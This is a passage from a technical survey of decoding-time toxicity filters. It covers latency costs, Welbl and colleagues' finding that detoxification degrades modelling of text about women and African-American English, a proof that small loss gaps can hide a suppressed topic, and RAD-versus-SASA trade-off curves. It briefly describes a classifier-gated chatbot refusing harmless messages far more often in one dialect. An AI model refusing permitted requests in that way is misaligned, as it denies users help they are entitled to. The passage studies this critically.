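Users mostly notice the wait before they can start reading. At 60 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes 5 seconds, but a service that streams its text shows the first words almost at once. If a classifier must check the whole reply first, the user waits the full 5 seconds. Generating four candidates in parallel keeps the wait at about 5 seconds but quadruples the computation. A 40-token buffer like CARE's delays the first words by two thirds of a second, plus the time for any rollbacks. Tokens per second would not distinguish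 between these designs.

### Costs that fall on some groups more than others

Welbl and colleagues tested whether reducing toxicity makes a model worse at particular kinds of text. They measured the steered or retrained model's loss per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on text that people wrote. A higher loss means the model has become less able to predict, and therefore to write, that kind of text. The fluency tests above instead use an outside model to score machine-written text.

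Their main results come from filtering the training data, not from a decoding intervention. A model trained only on the least toxic documents had a loss 0.17 higher on harmless web pages and 0.9 higher on the most toxic ones. The other increases were uneven:

- The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well (3.412 and 3.414). After filtering, its loss rose more for text about women.
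- Among four ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.
- The loss rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, although it was already higher for the former (5.53 against 4.77).

The toxicity classifier is a likely reason that detoxification damages a model's handling of African-American English more. Perspective gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of the others. The researchers used the same score to filter training documents, so they probably removed more harmless text in that dialect. They cite a 2021 study by another team, also led by a researcher named Xu, that found the same effect.

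A decoding filter that uses such a classifier could cause the same problem more directly. If a chatbot refused every message that scored above 0.5, and its users wrote like the people in these samples, it would refuse 28% of messages in one dialect and 15% in the other.

The classifier's bias also distorts estimates of who benefits. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of the others. Human raters found no such gap. Their average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the scores.

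### A small loss can hide a missing topic

Welbl and colleagues also estimated how much filters that act at decoding time increase loss. With best-of-four, loss rose by between 0.09 and 0.13 for each of the six groups of people they examined. They prove that even a badly biased filter would show only a small increase, so these small, similar figures don't rule out bias.

Their proof concerns a filter that accepts every text its classifier approves and accepts a flagged text only with a small probability $e$. Otherwise it draws again. A flagged text then keeps at least a fraction $e$ of its original probability. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens $n$ gives the largest possible increase in loss per token:

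$$\text{increase} \le -\frac{\ln e}{n}$$

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags every text about female actors, and the filter accepts one flagged text in 100 million. If 1% of the model's texts were about female actors before filtering, about one in 10 billion will be afterwards. Yet the loss per token on a 200-token text about them rises by at most 18.4 / 200, or about 0.09, so perplexity rises by less than 10%. That increase in loss is about half of what training-data filtering caused on harmless web pages.

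The measure fails because the filter reduces the probability of the whole text, and the calculation averages that reduction over all the tokens, so the increase in loss per token looks smaller in longer texts. With a word ban, the measure instead overstates the effect. The ban gives any text containing a banned word a probability of 0, so a single occurrence makes the loss infinite, even if the model could have expressed the same idea in other words.

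Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small gap does not rule it out. Generating replies and counting differences between them is a better way to check a decoding filter. An operator can compare how often the model mentions each group with and without the filter, and check whether the model refuses the same harmless question more often when the user writes in a particular dialect.

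### Comparing methods over a range of strengths

Most interventions have an adjustable strength, so comparing two methods at a single setting can favour either one. The table shows a series of settings that Saglam and Kalogerias tried on Llama 3.1-8B, using AttaQ prompts and a temperature of 0.1. Toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's three continuations, averaged over the prompts.

| Strength | RAD toxicity | RAD perplexity | SASA toxicity | SASA perplexity |
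|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.222 | 3.11 | 0.222 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 3.10 | 0.221 | 3.08 |
| 50 | 0.146 | 3.35 | 0.212 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 0.113 | 3.92 | 0.212 | 3.10 |
| 300 | 0.061 | 9.70 | 0.189 | 3.49 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 19.88 | 0.169 | 5.17 |

When both methods use a strength of 500, RAD is less toxic and SASA is more fluent, so neither is clearly better. Comparisons across different strengths favor RAD. RAD at 50 has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than SASA at 300, and RAD at 100 beats SASA at 500 on both. If toxicity were plotted against perplexity, RAD's curve would lie below SASA's wherever the two differ noticeably.

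The curve also shows where further strength stops being worthwhile. Raising RAD's strength from 50 to 100 lowers toxicity by 0.033 and adds 0.57 to perplexity. Raising it from 100 to 500 lowers toxicity by another 0.068 but adds 16 to perplexity, which is about 14 times as much per unit of toxicity reduction. A test at one mild setting would have missed this, as well as the collapse under contrastive decoding, where full strength ruined nearly every good reply.

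Other decoding settings must stay the same, because they can strongly affect the results. In the same researchers' test of GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1, DExperts lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.527, although it had been one of the strongest methods in the usual tests. This is probably because often only one token passes the top-p filter at such a low temperature, which leaves DExperts nothing to adjust.

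One graph is seldom enough to compare methods, because their ranking can depend on which cost is plotted. TIDE reached a toxicity of 0.138 at a perplexity of 3.20 on AttaQ, better on both than RAD at 50, but it was slower on harder prompts, so RAD could look better on a graph of toxicity against time. Einbinder and colleagues plotted harmlessness against both helpfulness and similarity, with five strengths for each method, and their filter was clearly ahead only on similarity. Their guarantee about needless interventions helps an operator choose a point on the filter's curve, but it does not change the curve. Improving the curve requires a better estimate of which replies will be safe.
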